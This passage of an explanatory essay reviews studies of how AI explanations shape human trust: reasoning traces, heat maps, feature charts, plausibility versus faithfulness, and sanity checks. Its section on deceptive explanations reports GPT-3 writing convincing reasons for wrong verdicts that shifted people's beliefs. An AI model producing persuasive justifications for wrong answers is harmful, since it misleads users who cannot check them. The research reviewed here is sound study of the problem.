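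Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how these texts affect people who cannot check an answer for themselves. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of them correctly. The participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

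They were divided at random into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
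|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

The last column shows how far plausibility can differ from faithfulness. People were most likely to say they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read an argument by a different model, which had played no part in reaching it, and least likely when they read the text R1 wrote while working towards its answer.

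Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this, because traces made people accept more correct answers but no more wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for traces and 41 per cent for arguments on both sides. Each percentage for accepted answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points, such as the apparent benefit of two-sided arguments on wrong answers, could easily be due to chance.

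People judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Most of the answers that followed unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unconvincing trace can be a warning sign. A polished argument written afterwards would remove that sign.

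A reasoning trace can also help a model reach an answer even when people find the trace hard to follow. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which Siddhant Bhambri and others, including two of the same researchers, trained models on reasoning traces. The traces that worked best for training were ones that people rated as hard to interpret.

People may not be able to tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. For a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (2026), Umair Aziz had eight participants rate explanations of 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech. Their ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with measured faithfulness (below 0.03), and they trusted explanations of wrong decisions almost as much as explanations of right ones. But Aziz measured faithfulness by overlap with human annotations,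 which is a measure of agreement with human expectations, so the near-zero correlation does not show whether people can recognise a faithful explanation. The finding about trust does not depend on that measure, but with eight participants it is only suggestive.

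## What happens to trust when an explanation contradicts what people believe?

The people who read DeepSeek R1's reasoning could not check its answers, but anyone who sees a cat-and-dog classifier's answers can judge its accuracy without an explanation, because anyone can tell a cat from a dog. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested whether an odd explanation would change that judgement.

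Researchers showed 60 university students 40 photographs each, with labels that supposedly came from a classifier. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves so that either 95 or 70 per cent were right. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw red boxes around the parts of each picture supposedly behind the label. For one group the boxes marked eyes, ears, snouts and paws, and for another the background or patches of plain fur.

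The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photographs correctly. Those who had seen the senseless boxes expected more mistakes than either of the other groups. They also gave lower estimates of the classifier's percentage accuracy than students who had seen no boxes. This happened whether the labels had been 95 or 70 per cent correct. It may be reasonable to expect a classifier that looks at the background to do worse on new pictures, but these students had also watched it get most of 40 pictures right.

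Sensible boxes did not raise the estimates above those of students who saw no boxes. That group's estimates were already fairly accurate, so a good explanation had little to correct. Nourani and colleagues point out that a box around a patch of grass might be a faithful explanation, if the classifier used the grass.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 people to label 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then to label them again with a real classifier's labels beside them. One classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, one 76 per cent, and one, trained on reversed labels, 3 per cent. Some people also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or four picked at random. When the researchers deleted everything except the influential words,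 the classifiers gave the same answer as before at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 77 per cent when only the random words were left.

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlighting did. Highlighting random words lowered trust in the 76 per cent accurate classifier, but highlighting faithful ones did not. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust in the 97 per cent accurate classifier, so people trusted the best system most when it gave no explanation.

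It is hard to say why, because Papenmeier and colleagues varied whether the highlighting was faithful, not whether it looked sensible, and randomly highlighted words are usually neither. They also measured trust partly by how often people gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one. The best classifier made about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had only one chance to show trust this way.

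### Doctors, students and butterflies

If readers knew how faithful an explanation was, they could decide how much attention to pay to it. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) gave people this information and varied it separately from whether the explanation looked right.

Twenty-two doctors and 22 computer science students imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt various image classifiers, all described as 97 per cent accurate. For each classifier, they saw one image, a heat map and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The map marked either the part of the image that distinguishes the two classes or an irrelevant part. The score was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. Participants then rated the classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The classifiers, maps and scores were all fictitious.

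One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students did not. For another, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating.

| Who rated | Relevant map instead of irrelevant (high score / low score) | High score instead of low (relevant map / irrelevant map) |
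|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
| Taught students, butterflies | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Untaught doctors, butterflies | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |

People who knew the task judged the classifier mainly by whether the map marked the right place. One doctor wrote that this was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score. But a score of 0.05 means the map hardly describes the classifier, so where it points should not matter much. Doctors still rated a classifier 1.11 points lower when a map with this score pointed to the wrong part of the chest.

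In a third task, both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species with an extra line on its hindwings. A relevant map then raised ratings by between 0.95 and 1.63 points, while a high score raised them by no more than 0.3. One visual rule was enough to produce this effect, without years of training, although a lesson on where to look may also have suggested to participants that they should check the location.

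Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence is weak, because only one of the four effects of the score on laypeople was statistically significant, the 0.80 among doctors looking at butterflies. The students looking at X-rays hardly responded to anything.

The paper also misprints its threshold for significance. Running 36 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 can be expected to produce about two false positives, so Han and colleagues divided the threshold by 36. They print the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014. The doctors' 1.11 and the one significant effect on laypeople meet the correct threshold but not the printed one.

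The doctors' response to the faithfulness score was not significant under either threshold, though the 0.82 came close (p = 0.0026). With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The position of the map also mattered more to them when the score was high (1.81 against 1.11), which would be expected if they gave the score some weight. Han and colleagues did not test that difference, however.

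### Belief bias

Psychologists have long studied a similar tendency called belief bias, in which people judge an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. For example, if all cats are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no cats can fly. The same argument about birds is just as valid, but people are more likely to call it invalid because they know that birds fly.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, looked for belief bias in people trying to predict a model's behaviour. They gave 123 online workers short passages, each with a question, and asked them to mark the answer a model would give. After each attempt, the workers saw the model's actual answer. One model answered questions fairly well. The researchers trained another to follow a silly rule, which was to take the last word of the question and answer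 with the first place that word appeared in the passage.

Without explanations, people predicted the silly model's answer only 16 per cent of the time. They chose the true answer 48 per cent of the time, although they had already seen at least 15 examples of what the model did. Highlighting the ten words with the highest attributions raised correct predictions of the model's answer to 69 per cent when the attributions came from gradients, and to 58 per cent when they came from Integrated Gradients.

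An explanation can overcome a strong expectation, at least when people are asked to predict what the model will do rather than decide whether to trust it. Some of the improvement in their predictions may come from copying, because the highlighted words can include the answer.

People's beliefs also affected which explanation method seemed better. With the good model, people did slightly better with Integrated Gradients than with gradients (84 per cent against 79), but with the silly model they did clearly better with gradients. A researcher who tested only the good model would have recommended the method that helped less when the model behaved strangely. When a model behaves as people expect, they can predict its answers from their own knowledge, so their scores are a weaker measure of how much the explanations help.

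The researchers made even the good model behave unexpectedly by adding to the passages sentences that mislead such models but not people. People shown gradient highlights then correctly predicted the model's answer 49 per cent of the time and chose the true answer 60 per cent of the time.

### Surprising answers and surprising reasons

The borrower whose score fell after repaying a loan was surprised by both the lower score and FICO's reason for it. Most surprising explanations come with a surprising output, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. Chen and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 242 people.

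Participants used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a prediction from an invented model, with the more important fact highlighted. Of the 136 participants who saw the facts labeled with their real names, 70 had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Each judged eight people, who were either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with no schooling beyond middle school. The table gives the predictions for the younger group, which were reversed for the older group.

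| Prediction | Highlighted reason | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.71% |
| High income | Age | 83.57% |
| Low income | Age | 25.00% |
| Low income | Education | 22.14% |

The predictions in the first two rows are the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reason. Being 24 is a poor reason to predict a high income, and when the model appeared to use it, agreement fell by seven percentage points, from 127 judgements out of 140 to 117. The difference is statistically significant but small.

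Agreement was far lower in the last two rows, but the prediction itself had changed in those rows. Even people who ignored the highlighting would have rejected a prediction of low income for someone with a master's degree. Chen and colleagues warn that these comparisons therefore cannot show what the explanation contributed.

The other 106 participants saw the same cases with age and education renamed "feature A" and "feature B". They agreed with the model 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for everyone who saw the real names. People are evidently more willing to follow a model when they know nothing about the task. Half the predictions went against common expectations, and the 70 people in the table accepted most of the others, so the lower figure does not mean that people who understood the features distrusted the model in general.

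In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied whether an explanation could restore trust after a surprising output. The idea came from a university class in which some students had harsher markers than others. The students were reassured when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

In the experiment, 103 people on an online course graded their own essays and then received a grade based on marks from other students. An algorithm had corrected the marks for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Everyone saw their final grade. Some also read a description of the correction, and others saw the description and the individual marks before and after correction. Kizilcec counted a grade as a disappointment if it was more than two points below the grade the person had given themselves.

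On a scale from 0 to 6, people who saw only the grade had an average trust of 3.02 if it disappointed them and 4.18 if it did not. Among those who read how the correction worked, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.72 and 3.70. Among those who also saw the individual marks, the averages differed again, at 2.77 and 3.89.

Kizilcec concludes that some transparency builds trust but too much destroys it. With the description, average trust was 0.70 higher among disappointed people and 0.48 lower among satisfied people, and both differences helped close the gap between them. The 0.48 difference could be due to chance. Each of the six groups was small, and the measure of trust combined questions about fairness, accuracy, understanding and the other students. Disappointment was also not randomly assigned, and people who overrate their essays may differ in other ways.

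Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, likewise found that the same information can affect people in opposite ways. When they showed users how a system detects emotion in writing, some came to think the system was more accurate, and others less. Averaging over all users would hide such effects.

### Noticing when a model is wrong

People's beliefs can make them reject a model that is right, but they also need those beliefs to notice when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this. Let f be the rule that gives the right answers and g the model. For an input x, the model predicts g(x), and a method such as SHAP or LIME produces an explanation e from g and x alone. Then

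P(model is wrong | x, g, e) = P(model is wrong | x, g)

because anyone who knew the model and the input completely would learn nothing more from the explanation. Real readers do not know the model completely, so the explanation can still teach them about g, but it contains no information about f that is not already in the model. If they have no knowledge of the task, their best course is to follow the prediction, with or without an explanation.

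Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who cannot read any human language. A model sorts articles by topic, and an explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article the model has classified as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the association is correct. It would be no more suspicious if the highlighted word were "parliament".

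The theorem assumes that the case is new and that the model's prediction is the best it can make from what it has learned. It also assumes that the reader has no relevant intuition, which is rarely true of doctors or loan officers. Intuition can help them recognise that an input is irrelevant, as race should be to a prediction of reoffending, or that a relevant input is having the wrong effect, as when more education raises the predicted risk. Developers can also supply the missing information about f, for example by reporting that the model is right 90 per cent of the time when "Chicago" is an important word.

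An explanation derived only from the model can therefore expose a mistake only if it conflicts with something the reader knows or believes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the income experiment does not test the theorem directly. Whether real readers catch mistakes this way is a separate question.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, expected that they would. In their study, 218 people read the CVs of six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. An algorithm had supposedly scored each applicant's suitability. Three of the scores matched the average judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40 per cent too low. Participants gave their own rating from 0 to 100 and said how much they trusted the algorithm and whether they had expected its score.

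Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade lowering the score a lot and their English lowering it somewhat, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Participants could have seen that something was wrong by comparing the chart with the CV.

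On five-point scales, people found the wrong scores 0.62 points more unexpected than the right ones and trusted the algorithm 0.44 points less. Each extra point of unexpectedness went with 0.72 points less trust, so the violated expectations account statistically for the whole loss of trust (0.62 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45). Participants' ratings were also 12.3 points further from the wrong scores than from the right ones, but unexpectedness accounts for only 5.3 of those points.

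This analysis cannot prove that surprise caused the distrust. Participants answered both questions at the same time, so someone who already distrusted the algorithm might have called its score unexpected. Hunsicker and colleagues also made expectation violation central to their analysis only after registering their original plan.

People who saw the charts did not find the wrong scores any more unexpected than people without charts did. They felt that they understood the algorithm better, but they stayed closer to the wrong scores. For the correct scores, the charts made no difference. Hunsicker and colleagues had not planned this comparison as a main test and tried only one kind of chart, but the result is the opposite of what they had hoped for. They suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

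In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds 42.9 per cent of the time. They did so in 48 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

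The odds of people changing their minds were 6.5 times as high when a suggestion came with a written explanation, and 4.9 times as high when it came with a bar chart, as when it had no explanation. Highlighting in the data table had no clear effect, although all three formats showed the same kind of information. These estimates are imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 22 for written explanations. The study also tested highlighting in one round, with an invented model, and text and charts in another, with a real model.

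Explanations could persuade people without helping them tell whether the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read written explanations switched to the AI's answer 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. Across all formats, people's accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. The AI alone would have got 11 of the 15 cases right, or 73 per cent, so people's own knowledge added nothing to its performance.

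Part of the reason may be that people hardly read explanations they don't think they need. Participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. In one such case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those who saw the explanation did not follow the instruction. People could easily miss a strange reason for an expected answer in the same way.

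### Why the results differ

Students in Nourani's experiment doubted a classifier that was usually right because its boxes made no sense, whereas misleading charts led participants in Hunsicker's hiring study to follow an algorithm that was wrong. Both results can be true partly because the studies measured different things. Nourani and colleagues asked people what they thought of the system, and Hunsicker and colleagues also recorded how far people followed it. The charts in the hiring study changed people's ratings of the applicants but had no noticeable effect on the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues also found a mismatch between what people did and what they said.

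In an earlier study by the Bremen team that ran the drop-out experiment, explanations may have raised people's reported trust in an AI while making them less likely to adopt its answers (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023, *My, my, how can I resist you?*). The team asked 80 people whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them the predictions of an AI that was right half the time. For half of the participants, each prediction came with a plausible reason that ChatGPT had written from a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. Yet the group with explanations reported more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire,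 so these results are at most a hint.

Nobody in that study remarked that some of the reasons mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. In fact there was no AI, and the reasons were invented. Nourani, Han, Chen and Hunsicker and their colleagues all used invented explanations because they let researchers control exactly how strange a reason looks. But researchers cannot use them to test whether a true explanation would have helped, because there is no model for people to understand. Invented explanations also tend to be either obviously sensible or obviously senseless. Real highlighting, like that of Papenmeier and colleagues, can mix the two, and a reader may lose confidence because of one odd word among three good ones.

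Trust also depends on whether the answer or the explanation is surprising. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the labels were mostly what people expected and only the boxes were odd, so the boxes gave people a reason to doubt a system they would otherwise have trusted. In the hiring experiment, the low score surprised people, and the chart gave them a reason to accept it.

The hiring charts were also strange, but this was harder to see. Every qualification in them was relevant to the job, but good grades mistakenly counted against an applicant. People can see at a glance that a box around a patch of grass is wrong, but they have to compare the chart with the CV to notice that a bar points the wrong way. They may therefore be quicker to object to an input that seems irrelevant than to a relevant input with an unexpected effect, though none of these experiments compared the two directly with the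 answer held fixed. If the difference is real, readers of a non-linear model's explanations would tend to reject useful inputs that look odd, such as the recording that cancels noise in a brain scan, and to overlook familiar inputs whose effect has the wrong sign.

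## Should an explanation be judged by whether it convinces?

Developers whose users reject a faithful explanation can switch to a method whose explanations people find easier to accept. In one study that Jin and colleagues cite in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, 8 of 25 practitioners picked an explanation method for its plausibility. Jin and colleagues argue that developers should not use plausibility to evaluate or optimise methods, even when the explanations are also reasonably faithful.

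### Good reasons and right answers

In conversation, it makes sense to prefer convincing reasons, because people who can give a good reason for a conclusion are more likely to be right. Jin and colleagues point out that nothing in the design of most explanation methods makes convincing explanations more likely to accompany correct predictions. In an earlier study of two medical-imaging tasks, they found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions.

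Switching to a more plausible explanation method does not correct the model's mistakes, but it does make the explanations of those mistakes more convincing. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods on models that graded brain tumours from MRI scans with about 89 per cent accuracy. They measured plausibility by how much of the highlighting fell inside the tumour. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong predictions. This is close to true by definition, since an explanation has to be plausible to count as misleading, but users would still see more misleading explanations if developers chose methods for their plausibility.

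Jin and colleagues also prove that explanations cannot make a person and a model more accurate together than the better of the two alone if their plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. Suppose the model is right with probability a, and the person accepts a share r of its right suggestions and a share w of its wrong ones. In the remaining cases the person decides alone and is right with probability h. Then

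joint accuracy = a × r + h × [1 − a × r − (1 − a) × w]

Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and a person is right 70 per cent. If convincing explanations lead the person to accept 90 per cent of all suggestions, right or wrong, their joint accuracy is 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.79, slightly worse than the model alone. If the person accepts 90 per cent of the right suggestions but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, joint accuracy rises to 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.87. The calculation assumes that the person is equally accurate on all the cases they decide themselves, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for the model may be hard for people too.

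Freiesleben and König (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*. They distinguish explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. A program given only one of a model's decisions could still produce a good justification for it, but could not determine the actual reasons. Freiesleben and König accept that people often justify their actions without knowing why they acted, but they want a higher standard for machines. They think an explanation should help people decide whether or not to trust a model.

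Jacovi and Goldberg see a conflict of interest in explanations designed to persuade. People who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, even when it was. Designers who build a system to persuade therefore have a different goal from its users, and when the model is wrong, an otherwise innocent mistake becomes more like a lie. They call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue", and would have the system show the steps behind a decision and let readers judge whether those steps make sense.

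Readers can understand a step without agreeing with it. Jin and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies. If a heat map highlights the flower under a bee, the viewer cannot tell what the model detected there. A caption stating that the model relied on the flower would make the explanation clear, although a flower is still a poor reason to call an insect a bee. The captioned map would score badly on plausibility, but a developer could use it to see what to fix.

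### When convincing explanations mislead

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more persuasive a wrong answer becomes when it comes with a convincing reason. They asked 589 Americans to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their ratings. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

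For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. GPT-3 was instructed to complete a sentence such as "This is false because" regardless of whether the headline was true, so its explanations were justifications in Freiesleben and König's sense.

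Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the honest explanations may have had less effect because people who had already judged a headline correctly had little to revise. The researchers also selected the better explanations from GPT-3's output, although current models would need much less selection. People found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. This offers some protection, but a deceptive explanation can still be logically valid if it starts from a false premise.

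Knowing the subject protects people better. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong and came with deliberately persuasive explanations. After each question, people rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

| Basis for trust | Wrong answers | Right answers |
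|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People said they had relied on the explanation about 65 per cent of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Fan and colleagues did not assign people to use or ignore the explanations, and people presumably used their own knowledge when they had some, so the results do not show that ignoring the explanations would have helped. The results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem that an explanation derived from the model alone cannot reveal a mistake to someone who knows nothing about the task.

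A bad explanation can also spoil good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated version of ChatGPT. The advice was right for 13 puzzles, but the explanation was misleading for six of these. In one puzzle, the system correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word in a list, but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

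The students solved fewer puzzles when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. Their confidence did not differ significantly, which suggests to Cabitza and colleagues that the students had not noticed the explanations were misleading. But the good and misleading explanations accompanied different puzzles, so some of the gap could be due to differences in difficulty. Cabitza and colleagues also call the study exploratory.

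### What disbelief is worth

These misleading explanations were false, but a faithful explanation that only looks wrong could have the same effect. An explanation that nobody accepts changes nothing at best, and it does harm if it leads people to ignore a correct prediction. For example, a doctor may find it absurd that a large breakfast lowers a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, and so order treatment the patient does not need.

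Some evidence suggests that plausibility affects experts' decisions. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a heat map. On a scale from 0 to 10, the surgeons rated the heat maps' plausibility at an average of 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model, and 3.82 when it did not. Agreement may also partly explain the higher ratings, since surgeons who had already reached the model's answer would probably find that the heat map matched their own judgement.

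Disbelief is also useful when it exposes a faulty model. How useful depends on how often sound models produce odd explanations too. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models rest on a spurious pattern and that 80 of these give an explanation that looks odd. If 20 per cent of the 900 sound models do so as well, that makes another 180 odd explanations, and

P(faulty | odd explanation) = 80 / (80 + 180) = 0.31

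An odd explanation then triples the chance that the model is faulty, from 10 per cent to 31 per cent. But flexible non-linear models often find real but unexpected patterns. If half of the sound models give odd explanations, the chance of a fault rises only to 80 / (80 + 450), or 15 per cent.

Even so, examining only the odd-looking models saves work. Finding 80 faulty models would take about 800 checks at random, but only 260 checks of odd-looking models in the first case and 530 in the second. Most of the odd-looking models are sound in both cases, so disbelief is a good reason to investigate a model but not to reject it.

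The same numbers show that a developer who makes every explanation convincing can lose a way to spot faulty models. Suppose that under a new method only 20 of the 100 faulty models look odd, while 180 of the sound ones still do. The chance that an odd-looking model is faulty is then 20 / 200, or 10 per cent, the same as before anyone looked at an explanation. Users would have fewer complaints, but the remaining complaints would not help identify faulty models.

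Nobody knows the true rates, and they surely differ between methods and tasks. Jin and colleagues cite a study of a model that detected enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, in which two of six explanation methods did well at revealing a known spurious signal. In another study they cite, covering five image tasks, the methods were only sometimes reliable. Their own work on brain tumours found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between how plausible an explanation was and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

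They suggest making this relationship the goal. A good method would then produce explanations that look convincing when the model is right and odd when it is wrong, and developers would test how well it helps people catch errors or bias. They compare an explanation to a statistical test, which nobody should design to favour one hypothesis. Their goal is better than plausibility alone, but it still counts against a faithful explanation when the model reaches a right answer through an unexpected pattern, like the one about breakfast.

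An explanation can be hard to believe because it misdescribes the model, because the model relies on a pattern that does not hold elsewhere, or because the person's own expectation is wrong. It makes sense to check these possibilities in that order. Nobody can learn what is wrong with a model from an explanation that misdescribes it, and a pattern that disappears in new data is no reason to change a belief.

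### Is the explanation faithful?

One simple test is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. If the lender replaced the 2 and the 4 in its loan score with random numbers, and the explanation of an applicant's score stayed the same, the explanation could not be describing the score.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to heat maps from image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising each image, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained model.

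Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of the image, changed in both tests, as they should. But Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradient to give cleaner pictures, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps, like those in the watermark experiment, resembled the output of an edge detector. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason to answer "bird", so viewers have no cause to doubt the map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods fully passed.

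Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible after several layers had been made random, but the map no longer marked the same pixels as supporting the answer. A correlation that took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer fell to about zero almost at once. Someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed the change.

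*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses these tests to check its own heat maps, as do other researchers. But Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail them because of the images rather than a flaw in the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, just as a trained one does. The two networks' heat maps would then look alike even if both were faithful.

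To avoid this, they made images out of two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained classifier, but both photographs for an untrained network. It therefore passed this test after failing the original ones. Plain gradients also passed.

Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map which does not depend on the model is useless for explaining it. They worry that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods passed once the task was suitable. Failing on one kind of image is therefore a reason for caution but does not settle whether a method works, and passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. Adebayo and colleagues also present their tests as checks to run before using a method. A map that passes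 could still give the most weight to the wrong pixels.

### Does the pattern hold in new data?

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, by Oh and Jin (2026; a different Jin), describes a case in which odd explanations led researchers to a real fault. Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on new images from the same sources. But the heat maps used to explain the networks' predictions highlighted the edges of the images and the markers showing which side of the body is which.

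The researchers tested whether the maps were faithful by swapping the markers between positive and negative X-rays. The swaps changed the networks' outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so any visual difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis. On X-rays from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

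New data can expose a spurious pattern only if the pattern does not hold in that data. Reviews from another city would expose the "Chicago" pattern, but records from other hospitals would not expose the asthma pattern if those hospitals also treated asthma patients urgently.

Oh and Jin give a harder example, also from the study of COVID-19. The way a patient sits or lies for an X-ray may be related to the diagnosis in every dataset that researchers can obtain. One model could rely on the lungs and another on the patient's position. If both features predict the diagnosis equally well everywhere, both models give the same answers and pass the same tests. Another dataset would distinguish them only if position stopped predicting the diagnosis there, and in this example it never does.

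An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would settle the matter. Researchers could add signs of disease to an image without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. But someone would first have to suspect that position matters. Accuracy tests will not raise that suspicion, but a faithful explanation that strikes a radiologist as odd might.

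### Is the expectation sound?

If the explanation is faithful and the pattern holds wherever anyone can test it, the reader should ask where the expectation came from. It may concern a different question, as in the breakfast example, where the doctor's beliefs are about what causes diabetes. It may come only from a general habit of expecting straight lines. Or it may rest on something missing from the model's data, such as the knowledge that hospitals treat asthma patients urgently, in which case the reader should trust the expectation over the model's pattern.

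Selbst and Barocas think intuition works well for recognising reasons that are obviously good or obviously bad, but not for judging reasons that are simply strange. People who rely on intuition therefore need a rule for the strange cases, and they disagree about which rule to use. Computer scientists tend to keep a pattern unless it looks clearly wrong. When a pattern puts a protected group at a disadvantage, some legal scholars would reject it unless it looks clearly right.

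James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, for example, imagine a hiring model that uses applicants' taste in music, which predicts both how well they will do the job and whether they belong to a protected group. If the employer cannot explain the link between music and the job, they would presume that the model is really using group membership. Selbst and Barocas reply that taste in music might reflect some other relevant trait that nobody has identified, so the employer's failure to explain the link does not show that there is no explanation.

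Selbst and Barocas propose asking instead how people built the model. Developers would record what they wanted the model to achieve, which data and inputs they considered, what they rejected and why, and how staff would use the output. In their example, a lender scores applicants partly on social media data, and the scores turn out to disadvantage Black applicants, who sue. The lender's engineer cannot say why the data predict default. If the law accepted only intuitive links between the data and default, the lender would lose at that point.

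With good records, the case could continue. They might show that the team had tested the model without the social media data and found a larger racial disparity. Banning the strange input would have hurt the applicants the ban was meant to protect. The records might instead show that more intuitive inputs would have worked equally well but cost more to collect. Selbst and Barocas think that is a harder case, which a court would have to weigh on its facts.

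Records can also reveal problems that no explanation of the model would. A lender could use accurate predictions of default to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who would accept excessive interest rates. A responsible lender might use an identical model, so the fault would lie entirely in the first lender's purpose.

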